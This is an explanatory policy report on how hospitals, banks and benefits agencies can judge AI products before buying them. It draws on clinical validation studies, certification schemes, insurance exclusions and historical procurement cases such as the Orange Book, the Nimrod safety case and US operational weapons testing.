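A later Michigan study showed how easily a test can overstate such a model's performance. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) obtained 0.87 on the same measure when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only those from before the first order for a blood culture. Doctors order that test when they already suspect an infection, so the model had apparently been detecting their suspicion. A hospital could therefore obtain 0.87 in an honest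 test on its own records and still buy a tool that gives its doctors little new information.

An inaccurate model can still be useful if staff respond to it well. In a randomised trial of about 600 emergency patients at a Cleveland hospital, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) displayed Epic's sepsis warning to doctors and notified a pharmacist. The typical patient received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0. The trial can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the pharmacist, but a hospital choosing what to buy needs to know their combined effect.

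### Disclosure and local testing in hospitals

A US rule from ONC (2024), the federal office for health technology, requires developers that supply predictive tools with certified health records software to explain where the tools came from and how they work. The rule is meant to let hospitals see how a developer built, trained and validated a tool, according to Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification*. It reaches most of the country because certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals, according to a government figure reported in Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

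The same office now wants to remove these disclosures, often called model cards. It published the proposal, known as HTI-5, on 29 December 2025 and took comments until 27 February 2026 (ASTP/ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2025). The office still described HTI-5 as a proposal in August 2026, so the disclosures were still required then. The law firm Reed Smith says the office cites a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's deregulation policy.

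The first reason has some merit, since a nurse with a sick patient won't read a model card. But the hospital's analysts need much of the information in the card to design a test. In the Epic case, they would have wanted to know how the developer defined sepsis and which hospitals' patient data it had used. Without the rule, each hospital would have to get this information through its contract.

The disclosure rule doesn't require hospitals to test the tools themselves, and many don't. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports that 65% of hospitals in a 2023 survey said they used predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to run these checks, so patients at poorer hospitals tend to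 get less tested tools.

### What certificates establish

Private buyers often ask for certificates because these are quick to check and the supplier pays for them. The best known, SOC 2, is technically an accountant's report rather than a certificate.

| | What the outsider examines | Tests the AI system's behaviour? | Who normally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls over security and, if the supplier chooses, availability, confidentiality, privacy and the processing of data | Not usually | Supplier |
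| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI: policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits | No | Supplier |
| AIUC-1 | A supplier's controls and an AI agent's responses to tests | Yes | Supplier |

A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months, so it is better evidence. For example, it might show that the supplier of a bank's AI assistant promptly closes the accounts of staff who leave. A buyer should read the system description at the front of the report, because the report may cover the supplier's main product but not its new AI feature.

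ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for a management system. A certified supplier should have a procedure for assessing the risks of its AI, but the standard sets no maximum error rate. Two certified suppliers could both follow their procedures and still sell products of very different quality.

AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, comes closer to what a buyer needs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, introduced it in 2025. Certification combines a review of controls with technical tests, including attempts to make the agent leak data or misuse its tools. Testers repeat these tests during the year, but they examine the agent in the supplier's configuration rather than the buyer's.

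A certifier paid by suppliers has a reason to be lenient, since a supplier that fails may go elsewhere. AIUC also arranges insurance for agents that meet its standard. This could make the standard stricter, because the insurer has to pay for a bad agent's mistakes, but it also gives AIUC two products to sell to the same customer. The record of claims is still too short to show whether the incentive to be strict or lenient is stronger. The full test report is much more informative than the certificate, so it is worth asking for.

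### What insurers exclude

Other insurers have mostly responded to AI by limiting what they cover. The law firm Fenwick compares this with how insurers handled cyber risk. Older policies covered some losses from cyberattacks only because they didn't exclude them. Insurers then added exclusions and began selling separate cyber policies.

In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many insurers use, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest exclusion described in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes harms such as defamation. A lawyer told the journal that insurers were increasingly applying to state regulators to use the forms. The exclusions are optional, and Jones Day (2026) notes that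 cyber or property policies may still cover some AI losses. Jones Day also reports that the insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion.

The effect of an AI exclusion depends on the product and the harm. Verisk's forms concern generative AI, so an assistant that writes letters could fall under them, while a model that only calculates a sepsis score does not. If a bank wrongly freezes a customer's account, the customer suffers a financial loss, which general liability insurance often doesn't cover even without an AI exclusion, so the bank should check its own professional liability policy and its supplier's. A supplier's promise to pay for damage is worth little if its insurer has excluded AI and the supplier has no money to pay with.

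### Evidence for small buyers

A hospital with 100 admissions a month can't repeat the Michigan study alone. To estimate the share of sepsis cases that a model catches to within five percentage points, when the true share is about a third, it would need this many cases:

n = 1.96² × 0.33 × 0.67 / 0.05² ≈ 340

At Michigan's rate of sepsis, the hospital would need about 5,100 admissions to see 340 cases, which would take more than four years. Ten hospitals of that size could collect them in five months if they used the same version of the model, the same alert threshold and the same definition of sepsis. Hospitals already buy supplies through joint purchasing groups, which could write this test into a shared contract.

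The model might do badly at one hospital without the pooled result showing it. Each hospital would contribute about 34 cases, too few for a precise estimate but enough to notice a large problem. If the model caught a third of cases overall but only four of one hospital's 34, the gap would probably not be due to chance, and that hospital should investigate before relying on the alerts. Small banks could share tests in a similar way, since the April guidance accepts validation by outside parties.

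Shared tests work best for products that customers use in much the same way. They are less informative about an assistant that each customer connects to different software. A credit union with one technician may do better with a more limited assistant that drafts replies from published product information but cannot access accounts or send anything. The technician could confirm those limits in a day, and staff could try the assistant on 200 old enquiries, including confusing and angry ones. If the credit union later wanted the assistant to freeze accounts, it would need far better evidence. A supplier's refusal to provide a test copy would then be a good reason to leave that job to staff.

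## How have purchasing rules worked for other technology risks?

Governments used purchasing rules to control risky technology decades before they bought AI systems. The armed forces of the United States and Britain had the most experience. They tried grades, mathematical proofs, written safety arguments, field trials and signed declarations, most of which now have a counterpart in AI procurement.

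### Secure computers and the Orange Book

Anderson's 1972 report on computers shared by people with different security clearances assumed that the government would write specifications and contractors would build to them. The Department of Defense later decided instead to publish criteria and grade companies' ordinary commercial products against them, as Lipner (2015) describes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*.

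The US Department of Defense published its criteria for evaluating computer security, known as the Orange Book after the colour of their cover, in 1983 and revised them in 1985. Each class required a set of security features and a level of assurance, meaning evidence that the features worked as designed. A1, the highest class, required much the same features as B3, the class below it, but far stronger evidence that the design was sound. Government evaluators, helped by staff from federally funded research centres, examined each product and decided its class.

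| Class | What it required | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can protect their own files | 1 |
| C2 | The system also controls and records each person's access | 32 |
| B1 | Files carry labels such as "Secret", which users can't override | 28 |
| B2, B3 and A1 | Increasingly rigorous design and proof | 15 |

The evaluators were willing to disappoint a large supplier. A draft of the criteria had named IBM's security product RACF as an example of class C2, but in 1984 RACF received only C1. According to Lipner, people at the time attributed the lower rating to a missing control that would have kept data from deleted files out of new ones. IBM's engineers thought the control would slow the product too much, although a competitor had included it.

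The Orange Book expected suppliers to start at C2, add labels to reach B1 and then build the highly secure systems that the military wanted. Few did. By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system that year because too few customers wanted it, and IBM gave away a B2 version of one of its operating systems. Commercial customers had no use for military labels, and government orders alone were too small to pay for the work.

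The government then concentrated on C2, the lower class. In 1987 it told agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, a policy promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92". Evaluators completed 24 evaluations in the eight years to 1991 and 52 in the next seven, though they evaluated some products more than once. Most large suppliers had their standard operating systems rated, so it was hard for an agency to buy one without a rating. Individual log-ins and access records are now common, but Lipner leaves open whether suppliers would have added them anyway.

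The ratings didn't make the products much harder to attack. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software, and rated products did no better than others. Suppliers had paid people to write design documents that satisfied the evaluators but didn't guide the programmers. In 2014 the scheme's American successor decided that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost. Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good. He reviewed drafts of it and later worked for Microsoft, so he knew the process well but also had a supplier's view of the burden.

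A security rating for Windows NT, Microsoft's operating system for businesses, didn't necessarily apply to the system a buyer used. Version 3.5 received a C2 rating only with networking and the floppy disk drive disabled, according to Linux Today's *NT scales C2 security heights*, which carries an article from The Register. Most offices wanted networking, so they would have been using an unrated configuration. The rating also didn't cover the next release, version 3.51. According to Microsoft's *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT*, the company left some components out to save the evaluators time, not because they would have failed. That may have been true, but buyers had only Microsoft's statement to rely on.

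Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999) reports that Windows NT 4.0 received its C2 rating on 2 December 1999, for servers and workstations in six roles, with and without a network. By then it had been on sale for more than three years, and Microsoft released its successor, Windows 2000, less than three months later.

The evaluators' *Frequently Asked Questions* warned that a rated product was not impenetrable and that the assessors might have missed something. It also cautioned that a supplier's claim to comply without an evaluation "often doesn't mean very much", because the supplier might interpret a requirement differently from an assessor.

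The benefits agency could use this kind of grade for its payment system's permission check. It would be much less useful for the assistant's letters, because no list of a model's features would show whether a claimant will understand what it writes.

### Safety-critical software in Britain

Software in a weapon or an aircraft can kill people if it fails, and tests can't cover every combination of inputs. In April 1991 the UK Ministry of Defence responded with Interim Defence Standard 00-55, which made formal methods compulsory for safety-critical software (Bradley, 1993, *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*). Engineers using formal methods describe mathematically what the software must do and prove that the program does it. For example, they might prove that no sequence of commands can release a weapon while its safety catch is on. The rule on approved suspensions described earlier is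 a modest version of the same idea.

The UK Ministry of Defence's 1991 standard, *Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment*, covered the methods and tools a company used to develop the software, but not the safety of the whole system. A program can meet its specification and still contribute to an accident if the specification is wrong.

A companion standard, 00-56, addressed part of this gap. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* describes it as covering hazard analysis and safety classification, which means working out what could go wrong, how serious it would be and which software is therefore critical. It had more practical origins than 00-55. *Safety Management* (1991), an article in the Journal of Naval Engineering, reports that the standard's developers started from a large contractor's existing procedures and tried a draft on live projects.

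The Ministry gradually moved from prescribing methods to requiring a safety case, in which the supplier argues that its system is safe. It replaced the interim 00-55 in 1997, and a later edition of 00-56 superseded 00-55 altogether. Escher Technologies, which sells software-checking tools, says that 00-56 gave no detailed guidance on how to build a safety case for software. Engineers often went back to 00-55 for help.

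Engineers could use formal proof on real products. The first system built to try to meet all of the interim standard's requirements advised ships' crews on when helicopters could operate safely. Formal proof suited this task because engineers could write down the safe limits in advance. The benefits agency could specify an appeal deadline just as exactly, but it could not do the same for what makes a summary of a doctor's opinion fair.

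### The Chinook dispute

A buyer may also have to decide what to do when its experts can't verify a product. In the early 1990s the Royal Air Force was introducing an upgraded Chinook helicopter whose engines depended on new digital control software. Outside reviewers found so many anomalies in the code that they stopped before finishing. The Ministry of Defence's own test centre at Boscombe Down wanted the software rewritten before it would recommend the helicopter for use, but the Ministry put the helicopter into service anyway.

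In June 1994 one of these helicopters crashed on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. In 2011 the government withdrew a finding that the pilots were negligent. But nobody has shown that the software caused the crash, so it doesn't prove that the test centre was right about the danger.

An anomaly in code isn't necessarily a dangerous fault, and the Ministry had other evidence from tests and from the manufacturers. But the testers had said that they could not establish that the software was safe, not that it was unsafe, and the Ministry had not decided beforehand how to treat such a result. The benefits agency can avoid a similar dispute by stating in its plan that an inconclusive test counts as a failure and naming the official who may make an exception and must record the reason.

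The comparison is limited because an air force that grounds a helicopter may have to send people by a more dangerous route, while a benefits agency can keep paying claimants without its AI assistant.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case, which should have identified this danger.

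In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) investigated the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 for the British government. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the safety case with the Ministry of Defence's project team, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave its customer and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the work. BAE Systems had left many hazards "Open" or "Unclassified", some with only a vague recommendation for more work, according to the executive summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

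*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that about 40% of the risks in the Nimrod safety case had not been properly dealt with, including the one that proved fatal. The case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system where fuel and hot pipes were close together. The people who flew and repaired the aircraft had no part in writing the case, and very few knew it existed. The customer signed it off during a slide presentation.

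Haddon-Cave criticised military safety cases more generally for being long, obscure and expensive. Minor hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked whether the authors had followed the process but not whether the argument was sound. He thought the name "safety case" encouraged people to assume from the start that the equipment was safe. He proposed replacing safety cases with a short "Risk Case" that front-line staff would help to write and keep up to date.

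Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod Review, called safety cases invaluable when used properly and did not want to abolish them. Sujan et al. (2016) note that safety cases are an accepted method in several industries, but cite studies that found a lack of evidence for their effectiveness as a regulatory tool. The Nimrod case is only one failure, and when a good safety case prevents an accident, there is no accident to investigate.

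The Nimrod handover suggests that when the benefits agency receives a supplier's safety argument, it should ask how many hazards are still open and who has accepted the risk from each one. It should also ask caseworkers to read the argument, because they know what happens when the office is short-staffed or a claimant sends the wrong form.

Haddon-Cave's advice to bring the work in-house is harder to follow for AI. The RAF had engineers who knew the aircraft well, but the agency has nobody who knows how the developer trained the model. The agency can still write the argument itself and ask the supplier for the evidence it lacks. That would at least keep the supplier, which wants to make the sale, from deciding which hazards to mention.

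### Weapons testing in the United States

A weapon may work for its manufacturer's engineers on a clear day and fail for a tired crew in bad weather. Congress created an independent testing office in the Department of Defense to guard against this. CounselStack, a legal reference site, dates the law that created the office to 24 September 1983. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation heads the office, which is known as DOT&E.

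U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions". U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* bars the largest weapons programmes from going beyond low-rate production until this testing is complete. Low-rate production yields a small number of weapons for testing and lets the manufacturer prepare its factory. The Department can therefore still change its mind before it has paid for thousands of units.

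Other conditions make the test hard for a supplier to influence. According to PolicyRisk's legal summary, contractor staff who worked on a system are not allowed to run its operational tests, and computer simulations or document reviews alone don't count as operational testing. DOT&E's *Realistic Operational Conditions Guidance 3.0* calls for typical operators and maintainers, equipment that represents what the factory will produce, credible threats and, where appropriate, tests of a mission from start to finish. A similar test of the benefits assistant would use ordinary caseworkers, the exact version on offer and some forged medical letters, and would follow cases from the first upload to the final payment.

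The law requires the Department to complete the test but doesn't require the weapon to pass. The Director reports the results, and officials can still decide to buy the weapon. How well this works depends heavily on the Director's independence and on who can read the reports.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the Pentagon's operational test and evaluation office. He cited an internal review that had found redundant functions not required by law, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) quotes unnamed sources who attributed the cuts to senior leaders' frustration with the office's plan to oversee Golden Dome, the President's missile defence project.

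GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office, gives the effect on staff and workload:

| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), then 45 (January 2026) |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |

The office dropped about a third of its programmes, but each remaining post still had to cover nearly four programmes instead of three. Staff told GAO that they had to oversee weapons outside their expertise. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or the Department had cancelled them, rather than because of the cuts. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) also notes that GAO described a greater risk of undetected faults, not a confirmed case of one reaching troops.

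The office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a faster purchasing route, and its staff feared that the armed services could use this route to avoid testing. Hegseth has argued that accepting more risk in purchasing can reduce risk in operations, because troops may be worse off with old equipment than with new equipment that has been tested less. This argument is strongest when an enemy is improving quickly. It is much weaker for a benefits agency, which loses only some staff time if its AI assistant arrives three months late.

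In 2026 the office also removed its public reports from its open website. A defence official said adversaries could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is plausible, but some of the removed reports had been public for years, so adversaries could already have copied them. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation.

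Software has no natural equivalent of low-rate production, because a supplier can give 2,000 caseworkers access as easily as 20. An agency that wants such a checkpoint has to write it into the contract, for example by ordering 20 licences first and making the rest of the order depend on the results of a trial. Price would also be a poor basis for deciding which AI products need oversight. The testing law concentrates on programmes worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but an inexpensive AI product can affect all of an agency's claimants.

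### Face recognition and three kinds of test

Specialists in biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by their faces, fingerprints or other features, have a useful vocabulary for separating a test of a component from a test of a system in use. International testing standards distinguish three kinds of evaluation:

- A **technology evaluation** runs the matching software on a fixed collection of stored images.
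- A **scenario evaluation** has volunteers use a complete system in a mock-up of the intended place, such as an airport gate.
- An **operational evaluation** measures the system at the real site with the people who normally pass through it.

A technology evaluation is the easiest to repeat, and testers can run every supplier's software on the same images. It leaves out the camera, the lighting and the people who walk past looking at their phones. An operational evaluation includes all of these but is harder to score, because usually nobody finds out when the system fails to recognise a wanted man in a crowd.

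Results in use can differ greatly from laboratory results, as South Wales Police found when it used face recognition around the Champions League final in Cardiff in June 2017. The supplier, NEC, had done very well in NIST's laboratory tests, but according to the force's own figures, 2,297 of the 2,470 alerts, or 93%, were wrong. The force partly blamed poor-quality photographs that other organisations had supplied for its watch list.

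Better photographs would have helped, but the rarity of wanted people is also a problem. Suppose cameras scan 60,000 faces, including six of people on the watch list, and the software wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent people. Even if it finds all six, it will also produce about 60 false alerts, so about ten out of every 11 alerts will be wrong. The software would still be about 99.9% accurate, so the police, like the benefits agency, would learn far more from its precision.

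The three categories apply quite well to AI. A developer's benchmark resembles a technology evaluation, a trial on a copy of the agency's system is a scenario evaluation, and a pilot is an operational evaluation. A procurement officer could ask which of the three a bidder's figure comes from. One difference is that a face match has a correct answer, even when the police don't know it, whereas two experienced caseworkers may both have good reasons for disagreeing about whether the assistant should have recommended a suspension.

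### Cybersecurity declarations

Companies that supply the US armed forces hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as drawings of aircraft parts, and a small manufacturer may be easier to break into than the Pentagon. From the end of 2017, defence contracts required these companies to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements. The companies judged for themselves whether they complied. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general found that a group of contractors had not consistently put the required protections in place.

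The Department first asked for more precise declarations. Contractors still assessed themselves, but from late 2020 they had to report a score that started at 110 and fell by one, three or five points for most unmet requirements. A score is easier to compare than a general promise and easier to prove false, which matters under the False Claims Act.

The Department then introduced independent assessment through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which began to appear in contracts in November 2025. Companies with less sensitive information still assess themselves. Many others will need an outside assessor every three years, and a senior official must confirm each year that the company still complies. The Department took nearly eight years from the first deadline to reach this point, partly because of objections to the cost for small firms. The programme is too new to show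 whether certified companies suffer fewer thefts.

The US government has loosened its purchasing rules for ordinary software. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in a SolarWinds update that many agencies installed. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) responded in 2022 by telling federal agencies to obtain signed declarations from software producers that they followed secure development practices. In 2026, OMB withdrew this as a general requirement and let agencies decide what assurance they need. It considered the process burdensome and thought it had put compliance ahead of real security.

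Both programmes began with self-attestation, and the government became dissatisfied with it in both. It replaced self-attestation with outside checks in one programme and stopped generally requiring it in the other, partly because an assessor can visit a factory's computer room more easily than it can check how thousands of software producers write their code. Without the general requirement, an agency with skilled security staff may use its new freedom to ask better questions, but an agency without such staff may not ask any.

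These rules cover how a company protects information or develops software. Many of the requirements can be checked with a yes-or-no question, such as whether staff need a second form of identification to log in. As with the security certificates described earlier, meeting them is not evidence that an assistant's letters are correct.

### Airbags in the federal fleet

Purchasing can also help create a product that suppliers are reluctant to offer. In the early 1980s, airbags were rare in American cars, though engineers had worked on them for years. Manufacturers doubted that customers would pay for them, and low volumes kept unit costs high. In the mid-1980s GSA, which also buys cars for federal agencies, ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's-side airbags.

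The order mattered because design and tooling cost about the same for a few cars as for many. If those costs were, hypothetically, $10 million, they would add $10,000 to the price of each car in a run of 1,000, $2,000 in a run of 5,000, and $20 in a run of 500,000. A large first customer can therefore get a supplier past the stage at which the product looks far too expensive.

The cars also provided evidence from daily use, since some crashed and investigators could see how the airbags had worked. Other buyers could learn from this without paying for their own trial. But regulation did more than the purchase to make airbags standard. A 1984 federal regulation pushed manufacturers towards automatic protection for people in the front seats, and a 1991 law made airbags compulsory in new cars later in the decade. Nobody can say exactly how much the government's order sped up the market's development.

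The fleet also could not have revealed the danger airbags posed to children. In the 1990s, airbags killed a number of children in the front passenger seat, as well as some short adults who sat close to the steering wheel. The government cars had no passenger airbag and were driven mostly by adults at work. The benefits agency would make the same mistake if it piloted the assistant in an office where nearly all claimants write in fluent English and then introduced it everywhere.

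An airbag is a single part that stays the same after the factory fits it, so evidence gathered in 1986 about a car's airbag still applied to that car in 1990. Evidence about an AI assistant, however, can go out of date when the supplier next updates it.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who checked | What they checked | Did the evidence stay current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | Government evaluators | One version in one configuration | Rarely for long, as suppliers released new versions |
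| Standard 00-55 | Mainly the developer | Software against its specification | Until either changed |
| Nimrod safety case | Manufacturer and project team, with an outside adviser | Hazards on paper, many left open | No, few of the aircraft's users knew of it |
| Weapons testing | Military testers, overseen by an independent office | A production-like weapon in realistic use | Until the weapon or the threat changed |
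| Face recognition in Cardiff | The police force | The system at the real event | For similar events, cameras and photographs |
| NIST SP 800-171 | The contractor | Its own security practices | Only if the contractor kept it so |
| CMMC | An outside assessor, for many contracts | The same practices | Three years, with yearly declarations |
| Secure-software declaration | The producer | Its own development practices | Only if the producer kept it so |
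| Airbags | Crash investigators | Cars in daily use | Yes, because the part didn't change |

An independent checker was not enough in several of these cases. The Orange Book evaluators had no stake in selling Windows NT, but they rated a configuration that few offices would have wanted. The Nimrod project's independent adviser relied on the manufacturer's account of its own work. Weapons testing is the best model in the table for a high-stakes AI purchase because it combines an outside overseer with realistic use. It is also the most expensive, and the recent cuts show how easily it can be weakened by the officials whose projects it examines. A smaller buyer has the same problem if its testers report to the manager who promised to launch the assistant by April. The testers should report to somebody else, and their budget should be protected from cuts until the test is over.

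The last column is the most worrying for AI. Windows NT 4.0 received its rating more than three years after its release, and a CMMC certificate can be nearly three years old when a buyer relies on it. Three years may be acceptable for a company's log-in rules, but AI developers replace their leading models within months. An elaborate certificate for each version would often arrive after customers had moved to the next one. This gives the benefits agency another reason to prefer quick, repeatable tests and limits in the payment system.

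The Orange Book and the airbag order also show that government demand is more likely to change what suppliers offer when other customers want the same thing. Few customers outside the military wanted files labelled "Secret", so there was little market for the most secure computers, but many drivers wanted protection in a crash. Banks and hospitals, like benefits agencies, have reasons to want test copies, usable logs and advance notice of model changes. If twenty benefits agencies asked for all three in the same words, they would have a good chance of making them a normal part of the product.
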